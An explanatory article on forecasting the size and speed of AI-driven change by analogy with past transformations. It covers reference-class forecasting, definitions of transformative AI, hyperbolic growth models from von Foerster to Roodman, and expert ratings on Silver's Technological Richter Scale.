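# Using past transformations to forecast the size and speed of AI-driven change

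## What does it mean to forecast AI from the past?

Forecasts of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will change work and society are often based on comparisons with earlier transformations, usually the spread of electricity, the Industrial Revolution, the beginning of farming or the appearance of human beings. A forecaster takes one of these, estimates how much change it brought and how quickly, and assumes that AI will do something similar. Economists, historians and AI researchers have all made such forecasts, which range from decades of modest gains to a world economy that doubles every few weeks.

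Much of the disagreement about AI's effects is about history. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They argue that the two camps differ less over the technology than over how technological change works, including how far ahead anyone can predict it and what path it follows over the long run.

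### Reference classes and the outside view

Suppose a couple want to know what a new kitchen will cost. They can add up the cabinets, the plumbing and the builder's days, which gives an *inside view*, a forecast built from the details of the case itself. Or they can look at how other kitchen renovations in old houses turned out. Those renovations form a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to base a forecast on. A forecast based on the outcomes of those cases, without using the details of the new one, is an *outside view*. In *‘What’s my Lego?’*, Flyvbjerg and Gardner describe a Brooklyn couple whose kitchen took eight times as long as expected and ran almost 400% over budget, even though their architect had prepared careful plans.

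The British government has used the same idea for roads and railways since 2004. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the procedure in three steps. The planner chooses a class of finished projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The class for roads held 172 projects. About half of them overran their budgets by more than 15%, and a fifth by more than 32%. So whatever the route, soil or contractor, a planner with a £100 million estimate for a motorway should set aside £115 million for an even chance of staying within budget, or £132 million to cut the risk of an overrun to one in five.

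Flyvbjerg also retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose work with Amos Tversky is the basis for the method. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, but he had not thought to use this record when making his own guess. Kahneman's team took eight years.

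The method has a fairly good track record in project planning. In *Reference class forecasting* (2025), Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found several direct comparisons in which it beat conventional estimates, including one on 420 building projects in Turkey. It offered no clear advantage in Iceland, where the ordinary estimates for transport projects were already accurate. Researchers still dispute whether projects overrun because of optimism or because of complexity and honest error. Someone planning another road can mostly ignore this dispute, but it matters more for a new kind of case, because past outcomes are a guide only if the causes behind them are still at work.

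Flyvbjerg warns that a forecast from precedent can miss outcomes that lie outside every precedent, and that a good reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Both warnings apply to AI. Someone who compares AI with the great economic revolutions also has only two cases to work from, far fewer than the road planner's 172.

### The past cases in order

The events that forecasters compare with AI lie very unevenly in time, and the older dates are much less secure than the recent ones.

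| Change | Approximate date | How firm is the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Early human ancestors (the genus *Homo*) | 2 to 3 million years ago | Disputed; it depends on which fossils count |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago | Disputed; the oldest skulls differ in shape from those of living people |
| Language and symbolic culture | Between several hundred thousand and 40,000 years ago | Strongly disputed |
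| Farming | From 10,000 BC | Broadly agreed for the Middle East; later elsewhere |
| Cities | From 3500 BC | Disputed; it depends on what counts as a city |
| Industrial Revolution | Mid-18th to mid-19th century, in Britain | Broadly agreed, though its edges are blurred |
| Electricity | Late 19th century | Firm |
| Computers | 1940s, with wide use from about 1980 | Firm |

Language is the hardest to date because speech leaves no fossils. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) dates its evolution to between 40,000 and 50,000 years ago. Other researchers think it is far older, citing engraved ochre and shell beads from Africa that predate Roodman's range. They also note that all living peoples share the capacity for language, although their ancestors began to separate more than 100,000 years ago. The date matters to anyone looking for a pattern in the gaps between events, because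 the interval between language and farming more than triples if language began 150,000 years ago rather than 50,000.

### Transformative AI and general-purpose technologies

*Transformative AI*, the most widely used term for AI with very large effects, is defined by a historical comparison. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because the definition depends on an AI system's effect on the world, a system could meet it without matching people at everything or having anything like human consciousness, as Karnofsky explains.

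Karnofsky uses the agricultural and industrial revolutions both to define how large a change must be and as evidence that another could happen. Two such events have occurred in roughly the last 10,000 years, one of them within the past 300, so he thinks it is a mistake to dismiss a third as unprecedented. His more detailed definition gives three criteria, any of which is enough. Two of them use the same revolutions as a benchmark. One covers AI that could by itself do all the scientific work behind another technology of that importance, and the other covers AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives a transition on that scale. The third doesn't use the historical comparison and covers AI that can do, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages in 2016.

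Readers tend to underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, complains that the term reminds people of the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk, which usually means something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history and found a much larger change after the Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, object that nobody has still said what would make a future change "comparable", and that other authors use "transformative" for much smaller changes.

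A *general-purpose technology* ranks below a revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use a definition from the economist Richard Lipsey and his colleagues, who describe it as a technology that starts with much room for improvement and eventually becomes widely used, with many different uses and many spillover effects, meaning benefits to other industries and inventions. Electricity, the standard example, brought the light bulb and the telephone and changed how factories worked. Steam engines and computers also qualify. Nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy but do not qualify, because they have so few uses. A technology can qualify without being a revolution in Karnofsky's sense. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that electricity did not by itself change the nature of civilisation as farming did.

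### Size, speed and timing

Karnofsky's definition specifies how large a transition must be, but not how long it may take. The size of a change, how long it takes and when it begins are separate quantities. Farming changed almost everything about how people lived, but took thousands of years to displace hunting and gathering across most of the world. Smartphones reached most adults in rich countries in about a decade and changed far less. Someone who expects AI to matter as much as steam may therefore agree completely with someone who expects its effects to take forty years, since the first forecast is about size and the second is about speed.

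Arguments about AI often confuse these three quantities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a group of "economic skeptics" who hold a range of views on when very capable AI will arrive. They doubt that it will quickly transform the economy, and expect that transformation in the 2040s or later. Calling them sceptical about AI without saying which quantity they doubt misstates their position.

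Past transformations are mainly evidence about the size and speed of AI-driven change. To estimate its timing, Karnofsky used surveys of experts and long conversations with researchers about which technical problems remained, and he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Some projections of very long-run growth also produce a date for the next acceleration, though.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

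The economy's growth rate reflects both the size and the speed of change, and the shape of the growth curve matters a great deal. Under *exponential growth*, a quantity grows by the same percentage every year, so the time it takes to double, called its *doubling time*, stays fixed. Under *hyperbolic growth*, the percentage rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

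One formula covers both exponential and hyperbolic growth. Let Y be the size of the economy and let its growth rate be s × Y^B, where s is a positive constant. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling of Y divides the doubling time by 2^B. Some authors use "hyperbolic" only when B is exactly 1, which makes the growth rate proportional to size. The table compares two imaginary economies that start at size 1 and take 100 years to double for the first time. One grows exponentially, and the other grows hyperbolically with B equal to 1.

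| Growth in size | Exponential: years needed | Exponential: year reached | Hyperbolic: years needed | Hyperbolic: year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 to 4 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 4 to 8 | 100 | 300 | 25 | 175 |
| 8 to 16 | 100 | 400 | 12.5 | 187.5 |
| 16 to 32 | 100 | 500 | 6.25 | 193.75 |

The hyperbolic doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into the first 200 years, and the curve becomes infinite in year 200. No real economy can become infinite, so a hyperbolic curve must stop describing the world before it reaches that date, but we can't tell from the mathematics when it will stop.

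The historical record shows the world economy doubling in less and less time. Roodman's series for gross world product, the value of all goods and services produced in the world in a year, rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $741 billion in 1820 and about $74 trillion in 2019, all in 1990 dollars. That is nearly nine doublings before 1820, averaging 1,300 years each, and between six and seven since, averaging 30 years. The early numbers are rough; the first is an estimate of 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. Still, no plausible correction would make the series fit a single exponential curve. It is harder to tell whether the curve is hyperbolic, because a few long eras of steady growth, each faster than the last, would also shorten the doublings.

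### Four comparisons and the range of their answers

A forecaster can compare AI with a single technology, such as the steam engine or the electric motor, and look at how much that technology raised output and how long it took. They can also compare AI with the farming and industrial revolutions, which changed how nearly everyone lived. Another approach is to look for a pattern in the whole record of economic growth, over thousands of years, and extrapolate it. A forecaster can also compare AI with the emergence of humans, treating it as the arrival of a new kind of intelligence on a planet that an earlier arrival has already transformed.

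One author can hold more than one of these views. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that AI is starting to become a general-purpose technology, and that the effects of such technologies are usually very gradual and staggered. He also argues that if AI replaces human labour in most fields, the nearest parallels will be the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his account, the right comparison depends on what AI proves able to do.

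*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts at the modest end of the range. In all five groups surveyed, which included economists, employees of AI companies and the general public, the median forecast was for the US economy to grow 2.5% a year. That is a little above the usual baseline forecasts of 1.7% to 2.0%, and would double output in 28 years. The economists' reasons included slow adoption and the way earlier general-purpose technologies had affected the economy.

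Other estimates vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compiles several published scenarios. Converted to yearly rates, the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate adds about 0.12 percentage points to growth, and one from the bank Goldman Sachs adds 0.68. A model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reaches growth of 18% a year once machines can do all work. The AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30% or more by the end of this decade, which would double output in under three years. Not all of these estimates come from historical comparison; Acemoglu's, for instance, is based on the tasks AI can do. The most extreme figure does come from history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) reasoned from the jumps between past eras that another might double the economy in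 weeks.

O'Neill and colleagues attribute the spread largely to different expectations of the technology. AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, and most economists do not. But this can explain only part of the spread. Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts assuming that AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, and the economists' median growth forecast rose only to 3.5%. That increase would make the US economy 25% larger by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, but 3.5% is still far from 18%, let alone a doubling in weeks. Karger and colleagues traced most of the disagreement among their experts to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less of it to different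 beliefs about how soon such AI would exist.

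## How large were earlier changes, and where is AI placed among them?

Judging whether AI will matter as much as the Industrial Revolution requires some idea of how much the Industrial Revolution mattered. One method is to measure changes in things such as incomes, life spans or energy use and compare them with changes in other periods. Another is to rank events by judgement, which is cruder but can include effects that nobody measured. Forecasters have placed AI on both kinds of scale.

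### Incomes, life spans and energy

Muehlhauser's 2017 web essay, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, gives data on six measures of well-being and power from 1000 BC to AD 2000: life expectancy, output per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, military power and the share of people living in a democracy. All six curves bend sharply shortly after 1800. Life expectancy stayed between about 25 and 30 years until then and had risen by some 36 years by 2000. Output per person, in 1990 dollars, was between $90 and $200 from ancient times to 1800, then reached $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. Even Genghis Khan's conquests, which Muehlhauser estimates killed nearly a tenth of the world's population, did not change the long-run path of any of these measures.

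He concludes that important events can differ enormously in size. A universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to American life expectancy, less than a tenth of the gain since 1800.

Muehlhauser drew parts of the early curves flat himself. He had no data series for life expectancy or poverty before modern times, so he used a gently sloping line to represent what historians generally believe. His data on democracy start in 1800, and he set every earlier year to zero. He found no long-run data on happiness or social trust, and he gave up on charting slavery, which he thinks might be the best measure of political freedom. He also leaves out farming, the most likely rival to the Industrial Revolution, because it began before written records. He assumes that the Industrial Revolution caused the rise, a view he considers "quite plausibly wrong". Even large errors in the early figures would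 not erase a thirtyfold rise in income. The claim that nothing earlier came close is less secure, because a smooth hand-drawn line would not show earlier rises or falls.

Two of the six measures come from the historian Ian Morris, whose *The Measure of Civilization* (2013) goes back to before farming began. His social development index adds up scores for energy use per person, the size of the largest city, war-making capacity and information technology. The highest level any society had reached in 2000 earns 250 points on each, for a possible total of 1,000. He scored only the leading region of the West and the leading region of the East at each date. The West scores about 43 at the height of the Roman Empire and about 906 in 2000.

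The index is scaled to the year 2000, so two of its four parts add almost nothing to the score for most of history. Rome's military score is roughly a tenth of a point out of 250, and nearly 80% of Rome's total comes from energy use. Before 1800, the index therefore mostly measures energy use and, to a lesser extent, city size. It also covers only the two leading regions, and Muehlhauser guesses that a worldwide energy curve would be somewhat less steep.

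Muehlhauser and Morris both measure how much things changed, not how surprising the change was. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) plots the size of the world economy against its doubling time on logarithmic scales. The Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on the earlier trend, although AI Impacts calls the analysis very crude. The revolution could therefore have been enormous and still have continued an acceleration already under way.

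### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone sort technologies by the kind of change they bring, without calculating a score. To count as transformative, a technology must cause "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. They then ask how much of life the change affects and how extreme it is.

A 2022 paper distinguishes three levels of transformative technology. A *narrowly transformative* technology mainly changes one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed war. A *transformative* technology changes most parts of life, as general-purpose technologies such as electricity have done. Removing electricity now would probably kill a great many people. A *radically transformative* technology also shifts the basic measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. According to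 the paper, AI that existed at the time could already reach the narrow level through mass surveillance or swarms of armed drones. Computers that people operate in ordinary language might reach the middle level, and systems able to do most economically useful tasks might reach the top one.

The paper sets no numerical boundaries between its levels, so two people could agree on every effect of AI and still classify it differently. It also acknowledges that no single past technology clearly belongs at the top level. Steam is the obvious candidate because of its role in the Industrial Revolution, but historians do not agree that it alone was responsible. AI may fit the top level better than steam in one respect, since the term covers a cluster of technologies.

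### Industrial revolutions as multipliers of growth

Economic models can represent the size of a transformation as a change in the growth rate. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) added AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. They modeled one scenario in which AI has the modest effect they attribute to earlier information technology, and another in which it matches an industrial revolution. For the second scenario, they estimated how much each of three past revolutions had multiplied the growth rate. The last column applies each multiplier to 1.8% a year, the growth rate of output per person in 2100 in the model without AI.

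| Revolution | Growth before and after | Multiplier | Implied growth in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, about 1760–1840 | English productivity: 2% to 5% a decade | 2.5 | 4.5% |
| Second, about 1870–1914 | World output per person: 0.54% to 1.20% a year | 2.24 | 4.0% |
| Digital, since 1970 | World output per person: 1.20% to 2.50% a year | 2.08 | 3.7% |

Ye and colleagues chose settings that produce growth of 4.1% in 2100, about 2.3 times the baseline. At that rate, income per person would double every 17 years instead of every 39. In the modest future, growth is 2.1%. If climate policy stays weak, AI adds 0.8°C to warming by 2100 under the high-growth precedent and 0.1°C under the modest one.

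The digital revolution is one of the three revolutions that more than doubled growth, but it is also the model for the future in which AI changes little. This inconsistency probably comes from the before-and-after method, which attributes to computers the effects of everything else that changed after 1970. World output per person was already growing fast in the 1950s and 1960s, when few firms had a computer.

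The steam multiplier has a different weakness, which is that it reflects only the first decades of the Industrial Revolution. English productivity grew 5% a decade then, or about half a percent a year, which is slow by modern standards. The thirtyfold rise in Muehlhauser's figures came from growth that continued, and sped up, for nearly two centuries. Multiplying today's growth by 2.5 leaves out the later growth that produced most of that rise.

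### The Technological Richter Scale

In his book *On the Edge* (2024), the American statistician Nate Silver proposed ranking technologies by judgement, on a scale he named after the Richter scale for earthquakes. *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, by thezvi, reproduces his definitions.

| Level | What belongs there | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A half-formed idea | A thought in the shower |
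| 2 | An idea put to use but never shared | A family's own way of brining chicken |
| 3 | An idea that enters the official record | A patent or prototype |
| 4 | An invention that somebody pays for | Any first commercial sale |
| 5 | A commercial success that matters in its category | Cool Ranch Doritos; a leading windscreen-wiper brand |
| 6 | A candidate for technology of the year, with some effects outside its field | Post-it notes (low 6); the video recorder (high 6) |
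| 7 | A leading invention of the decade, which changes everyday life | Credit cards (low 7); social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, which disrupts all of society | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions ever | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the whole planet | Humans becoming dominant; AI taking that position from them |

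Silver borrows two rules from earthquakes. Each level is ten times as powerful as the one below it and about ten times as rare. His labels, which run from the year to the decade to the century, roughly match the rule about rarity. He gives no unit for measuring power, so the rule about power can't be checked.

### What the expert panel expects

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers, who answer monthly surveys about AI. The survey also goes to the American public and to "superforecasters", people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In the first round, in summer 2025, panelists gave a probability that AI's net impact on society would reach each of Silver's levels from 5 to 10 by the end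 of 2040. Experts put the chance of level 9 or above at 32%, and the public at 22%.

The panel answered again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers (34%, 23% and 8.5%), while the public remained more cautious. Experts therefore gave levels 9 and 10 a combined 35%, only slightly more than the year before.

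Comparing the same people over time is more reliable, because the membership of the panel changes. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Most people (74%) moved by no more than one level from their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Answers about the most likely level shifted more clearly. The share of experts who chose level 8 rose from 38% to 53%, and superforecasters' most common choice changed from level 7 to level 8.

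These forecasts give AI much better odds of going beyond level 8 than Silver's rule about rarity would. If each level is ten times as rare as the one below, about one in ten technologies that reach level 8 should go on to level 9 or higher, and about one in a hundred to level 10. For AI, the experts' probabilities imply chances of one in two and roughly one in six. The experts evidently think AI is unlike the usual level 8 technology, so their forecast depends on an inside view of AI, even though the scale they use comes from history.

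### Why an average level misleads

If each level has ten times the impact of the last, the average impact that experts expect is far greater than the impact of a technology at their average level of 8.06, which is roughly the level of electricity. In the table, a level 8 technology has an impact of 1, and the remaining 30% of the experts' probability is counted as level 7.

| Level | Probability | Impact | Probability × impact | Share of expected impact |
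|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.2% |
| 8 | 35% | 1 | 0.35 | 2.5% |
| 9 | 24% | 10 | 2.40 | 17.4% |
| 10 | 11% | 100 | 11.00 | 79.8% |
| Total | 100% | | 13.78 | |

About 80% of the expected impact comes from the 11% chance of level 10. The expected impact is nearly 14 times that of electricity, whereas a technology at exactly level 8.06 would have only 1.15 times the impact of electricity. Each step on the Richter scale means ten times the shaking but about 32 times the energy. If impact grew by the energy factor instead, level 10 would account for 93% of the total.

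The same problem affects the change between the two surveys, when the experts' average rose by 0.20. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 8 would produce that rise and add 0.18 to the expected impact. Moving 10 points from level 8 to level 10 would produce the same rise but add 9.9, about 55 times as much. Readers can't distinguish these shifts from the average alone, so the full set of probabilities is much more useful.

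It also means that any estimate of expected impact depends mostly on one small probability, which people have little practice in judging. If the true chance of level 10 were 5%, with the other 6 percentage points moved to level 8, expected impact would fall by more than 40%. Expected impact is also different from expected benefit. Silver thinks a level 10 outcome would be either extremely good or extremely bad, and thezvi agrees but thinks the bad outcome is more likely.

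### How far the ratings can be trusted

Because the levels rise in tenfold steps, it matters that people place the same event on different levels. Silver's examples leave out the Industrial Revolution. Murphy and colleagues put it at level 9, alongside the printing press. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* also puts it below 10, a level it reserves for the rise of *Homo sapiens*. Yet in Muehlhauser's charts, the centuries after the printing press look much like those before it, while every curve bends at the Industrial Revolution. Two panelists who expect exactly the same future, with AI equaling the Industrial Revolution, will give different answers if one rates the revolution a 10 and the other a 9. The calculation above would treat that difference in labels as a tenfold difference in impact.

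Nuclear weapons are harder still to place. Silver gives them a 9 because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity, even though they have had little effect on daily life. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use them to illustrate their lowest level, because they measure how much life has changed rather than what might happen. Lower on his scale, Silver rates blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, above the microwave oven, but thezvi disputes this and moved blockchain to a low 6 at best after readers voted heavily against it.

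He also doubts that AI could stop at level 9, because he thinks AI powerful enough to rival agriculture would soon help build something more powerful and so reach level 10. If he is right, much of the 24% that experts give to level 9 belongs at level 10, at least in forecasts that extend beyond 2040.

Nobody can score these forecasts until the end of 2040, and even then there will be no measurement to compare them with. When a question has no reliable data source, Murphy and colleagues plan to ask the panelists at that time for their best estimate and treat it as the answer. They would presumably have to do this for a rating on Silver's scale, so the 2026 forecasts would be judged against what panelists think in 2040. Until then, the panel's shorter-range forecasts offer some check on its judgement, and AI has already moved faster than many forecasters expected. But people who predict next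 year's test scores well may still be poor at judging whether AI resembles electricity or the arrival of humans.

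## Has economic growth been speeding up for ten thousand years?

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a forecast that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population estimates and extrapolated it. The forecast was wrong, but later researchers have fitted similar curves to longer records, and to economic output as well as population. Some of them take the good fit as a reason to expect another great acceleration, most likely caused by AI. Their argument is much stronger if growth has been accelerating since the start of farming than if it sped up once, a few centuries ago, and then levelled off.

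### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot used 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Their formula is

N = 179 billion ÷ τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until the critical date, which came out at 2026.87. Because the exponent is so close to 1, halving the time left almost exactly doubles the population. In the growth formula s × Y^B, with population as Y, this is a B of almost exactly 1.

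The curve typically came within about 7% of the estimates, and the fitted date was uncertain by five and a half years either way. The fraction .87 of a year falls in mid-November. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that the choice of the 13th was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

The table compares the formula with the actual population in the middle of each year.

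| Year | Years left (τ) | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.4 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 36.4 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 26.4 | 7.0 billion | about 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 6.4 | 28.6 billion | about 7.8 billion |

In 1990 there were still slightly more people than the formula predicted. By 2000 its prediction was about 15% too high, and by 2020 it was more than three and a half times the actual population. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also dates the failure to the 1990s.

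The growth rate had stopped following the formula much earlier. It has been falling since the 1960s, according to Our World in Data (2025). In the 1980s the population grew by 1.8% a year, while the formula required 2.4%. The total still stayed close to the curve for about two decades because the population had grown faster than the formula in the 1950s and 1960s. This is a good reason to check any such curve against recent growth rates as well as totals.

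The formula also gives absurd results for the distant past. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, thinks von Foerster's whole paper was tongue in cheek, and that he expected people to bring the population under control well before 2026.

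### Kremer's million years of population

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) argues that more people produce more inventions, and that inventions allow the world to feed more people. The population's percentage growth rate should therefore be proportional to its size. If technology had instead advanced at a pace that didn't depend on the number of people, the population's size and growth rate would not be linked.

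To test this, he collected population estimates for 38 dates, from 125,000 people a million years ago (the "people" were *Homo erectus*) to 5.3 billion in 1990. The figures before 10,000 BC come from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey, those from 10,000 BC to 1900 from a historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and most of the later ones from the United Nations. Kremer calculated the average growth rate between each date and the next, which gave him 37 growth rates, and fitted a straight line relating them to the population at the start of each interval:

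growth (% a year) = −0.002 + 0.524 × population (billions)

Growth was therefore about half a percentage point faster for each extra billion people. The slope is clearly not zero, since its standard error is only 0.026. The constant, −0.002, is indistinguishable from zero, so growth was roughly proportional to population, as Kremer had predicted. The line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The table applies the slope to some of his dates.

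| Date | Population | Growth predicted by the slope | Growth until the next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.002% | 0.005% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1000 | 265 million | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 2.33% | 1.81% |

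Other dates fit less well. Kremer's figures show no growth between AD 200 and 400, and a fall after 1300 because of the Black Death. The relationship still held when he dropped the data from before 200 BC, and when he used three other scholars' population series, which gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. He also estimated the exponent, B, instead of assuming that growth was strictly proportional to population. The estimates ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, though Kremer advises treating them with caution.

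The 92% figure depends heavily on recent history. Of the 37 growth rates, 24 belong to intervals that began before 1700, when there were fewer than 600 million people and growth never exceeded 0.25% a year. These 24 points cluster in one corner of the graph, so the other 13 largely determine the slope. When Kremer gave more weight to the long early intervals, the line accounted for 62% of the variation. He also found signs of a break at 1800 when he left out the years after 1960, by which time rising incomes had begun to reduce birth rates.

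Kremer anticipated complaints about the early data. The proportional errors are no doubt large, he writes, but growth in prehistory was so close to zero that the absolute errors must be tiny. Random errors would tend to hide the pattern, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth after it look too fast. He also considers whether McEvedy and Jones might have guessed their numbers with an accelerating curve in mind. As far as he can tell, they instead pictured population jumping after a great invention such as farming and then levelling off.

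### Roodman's simulated histories

Population stopped following the curve in the 20th century, but output did not slow down as much, because people were getting richer. Roodman therefore uses gross world product, which he also considers a better guide to a society's capacity to innovate. His output figures for the years before 1800 are mostly population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income, so the choice makes little difference for that period, and the figures are not independent evidence about the ancient world.

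He estimates B at about 0.55, so a tenfold rise in output multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.55, or about 3.5. An economy growing at 1% a year would grow at 3.5% once it was ten times as large and at nearly 13% once it was a hundred times as large. Growth accelerates more gently than under von Foerster's formula, where a tenfold increase in size multiplies the growth rate by ten, but output still becomes infinite at a finite date.

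Wars, plagues and lucky inventions have lasting effects on growth, since a society that loses a third of its people has a smaller base from which to grow. Earlier curve-fitters had treated such events as scatter around a smooth line. Roodman built a model in which random shocks carry forward, fitted it to output from 10,000 BC to 2019, and used it to generate alternative histories that all start with the same $1.6 billion economy. In one of the 20 histories he plots, output explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it still has not done so by AD 5000. He also ran 10,000 histories, and actual output stayed between their 40th and 60th percentiles for most of the record.

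When Roodman's model starts from 10,000 BC, the median year of explosion is 1527. When it starts from the actual output of 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the chance that no explosion ever comes is one in 10^69. Roodman notes that these figures account for the randomness of history and the imprecision of his estimates, but not for the possibility that he has the wrong kind of model.

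His own test suggests that something is wrong with the model. He fitted it only to data up to 1700, simulated many paths from there to 1820, and found that actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. He repeated the exercise for other dates, each time using only earlier data. If the model were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly from 0 to 100%, with no runs of high or low values. But 1820, 1870 and 1913 all came out above the 90th percentile, and the four results since 1990 were low. Growth in the 19th century was faster than earlier history would suggest, even allowing for a general tendency to accelerate, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

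By a rough calculation, the recent shortfall in growth moves the projected date of infinite output from 2047 to about 2068. If we ignore random shocks, an economy τ years from infinite output grows at a rate of 1 ÷ (B × τ). With B at 0.55 and 28 years to go, growth in 2019 should have been about 6.5% a year. Output had actually taken 19 years to double, which is about 3.7% a year, and at that rate the equation puts infinite output about 49 years away. A forecaster using the date should probably add a few decades to it, and would have to keep adding to it for as long as the growth rate stays flat.

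### Yakovenko's late hyperbola

The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, reexamined population growth using figures up to 2023. He plotted one divided by the population against time. On this graph, a hyperbola with B equal to 1 is a straight line sloping down to zero, so it is easy to see when growth was hyperbolic.

Yakovenko finds that this held only from about 1700 to 2000. Between 10,000 and 3000 BC the population grew more or less exponentially, multiplying by 2.7 every 2,800 years, or doubling about every 1,900. (The abstract gives 2,080 years instead of 2,800, apparently a slip, since only 2,800 is consistent with the paper's other constants.) Growth then sped up very gradually. If that trend had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today, a tenth of the real number, and the curve would not become infinite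 until the year 3130. But in about 1693 the population switched to a steeper curve and began growing four times as fast. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The steeper curve becomes infinite in 2030, close to von Foerster's date.

So a single hyperbola does not fit the last 12,000 years, even in a study that broadly confirms von Foerster's result for the last three centuries. The date at which the curve reaches infinity is also less certain than the closeness of 2026 and 2030 suggests. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette had tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 with population data up to 2000, and got a decent fit for each by slightly adjusting the exponent.

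After 2000 the population fell below the hyperbola. Yakovenko modifies the formula so that it can't become infinite and gets a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put the population at about 8.3 billion in October 2026, already above the peak he forecast for 2030. His formula gives 8.17 billion for 2026. Part of the difference may come from his use of World Bank figures, which have recently been slightly lower than the United Nations'.

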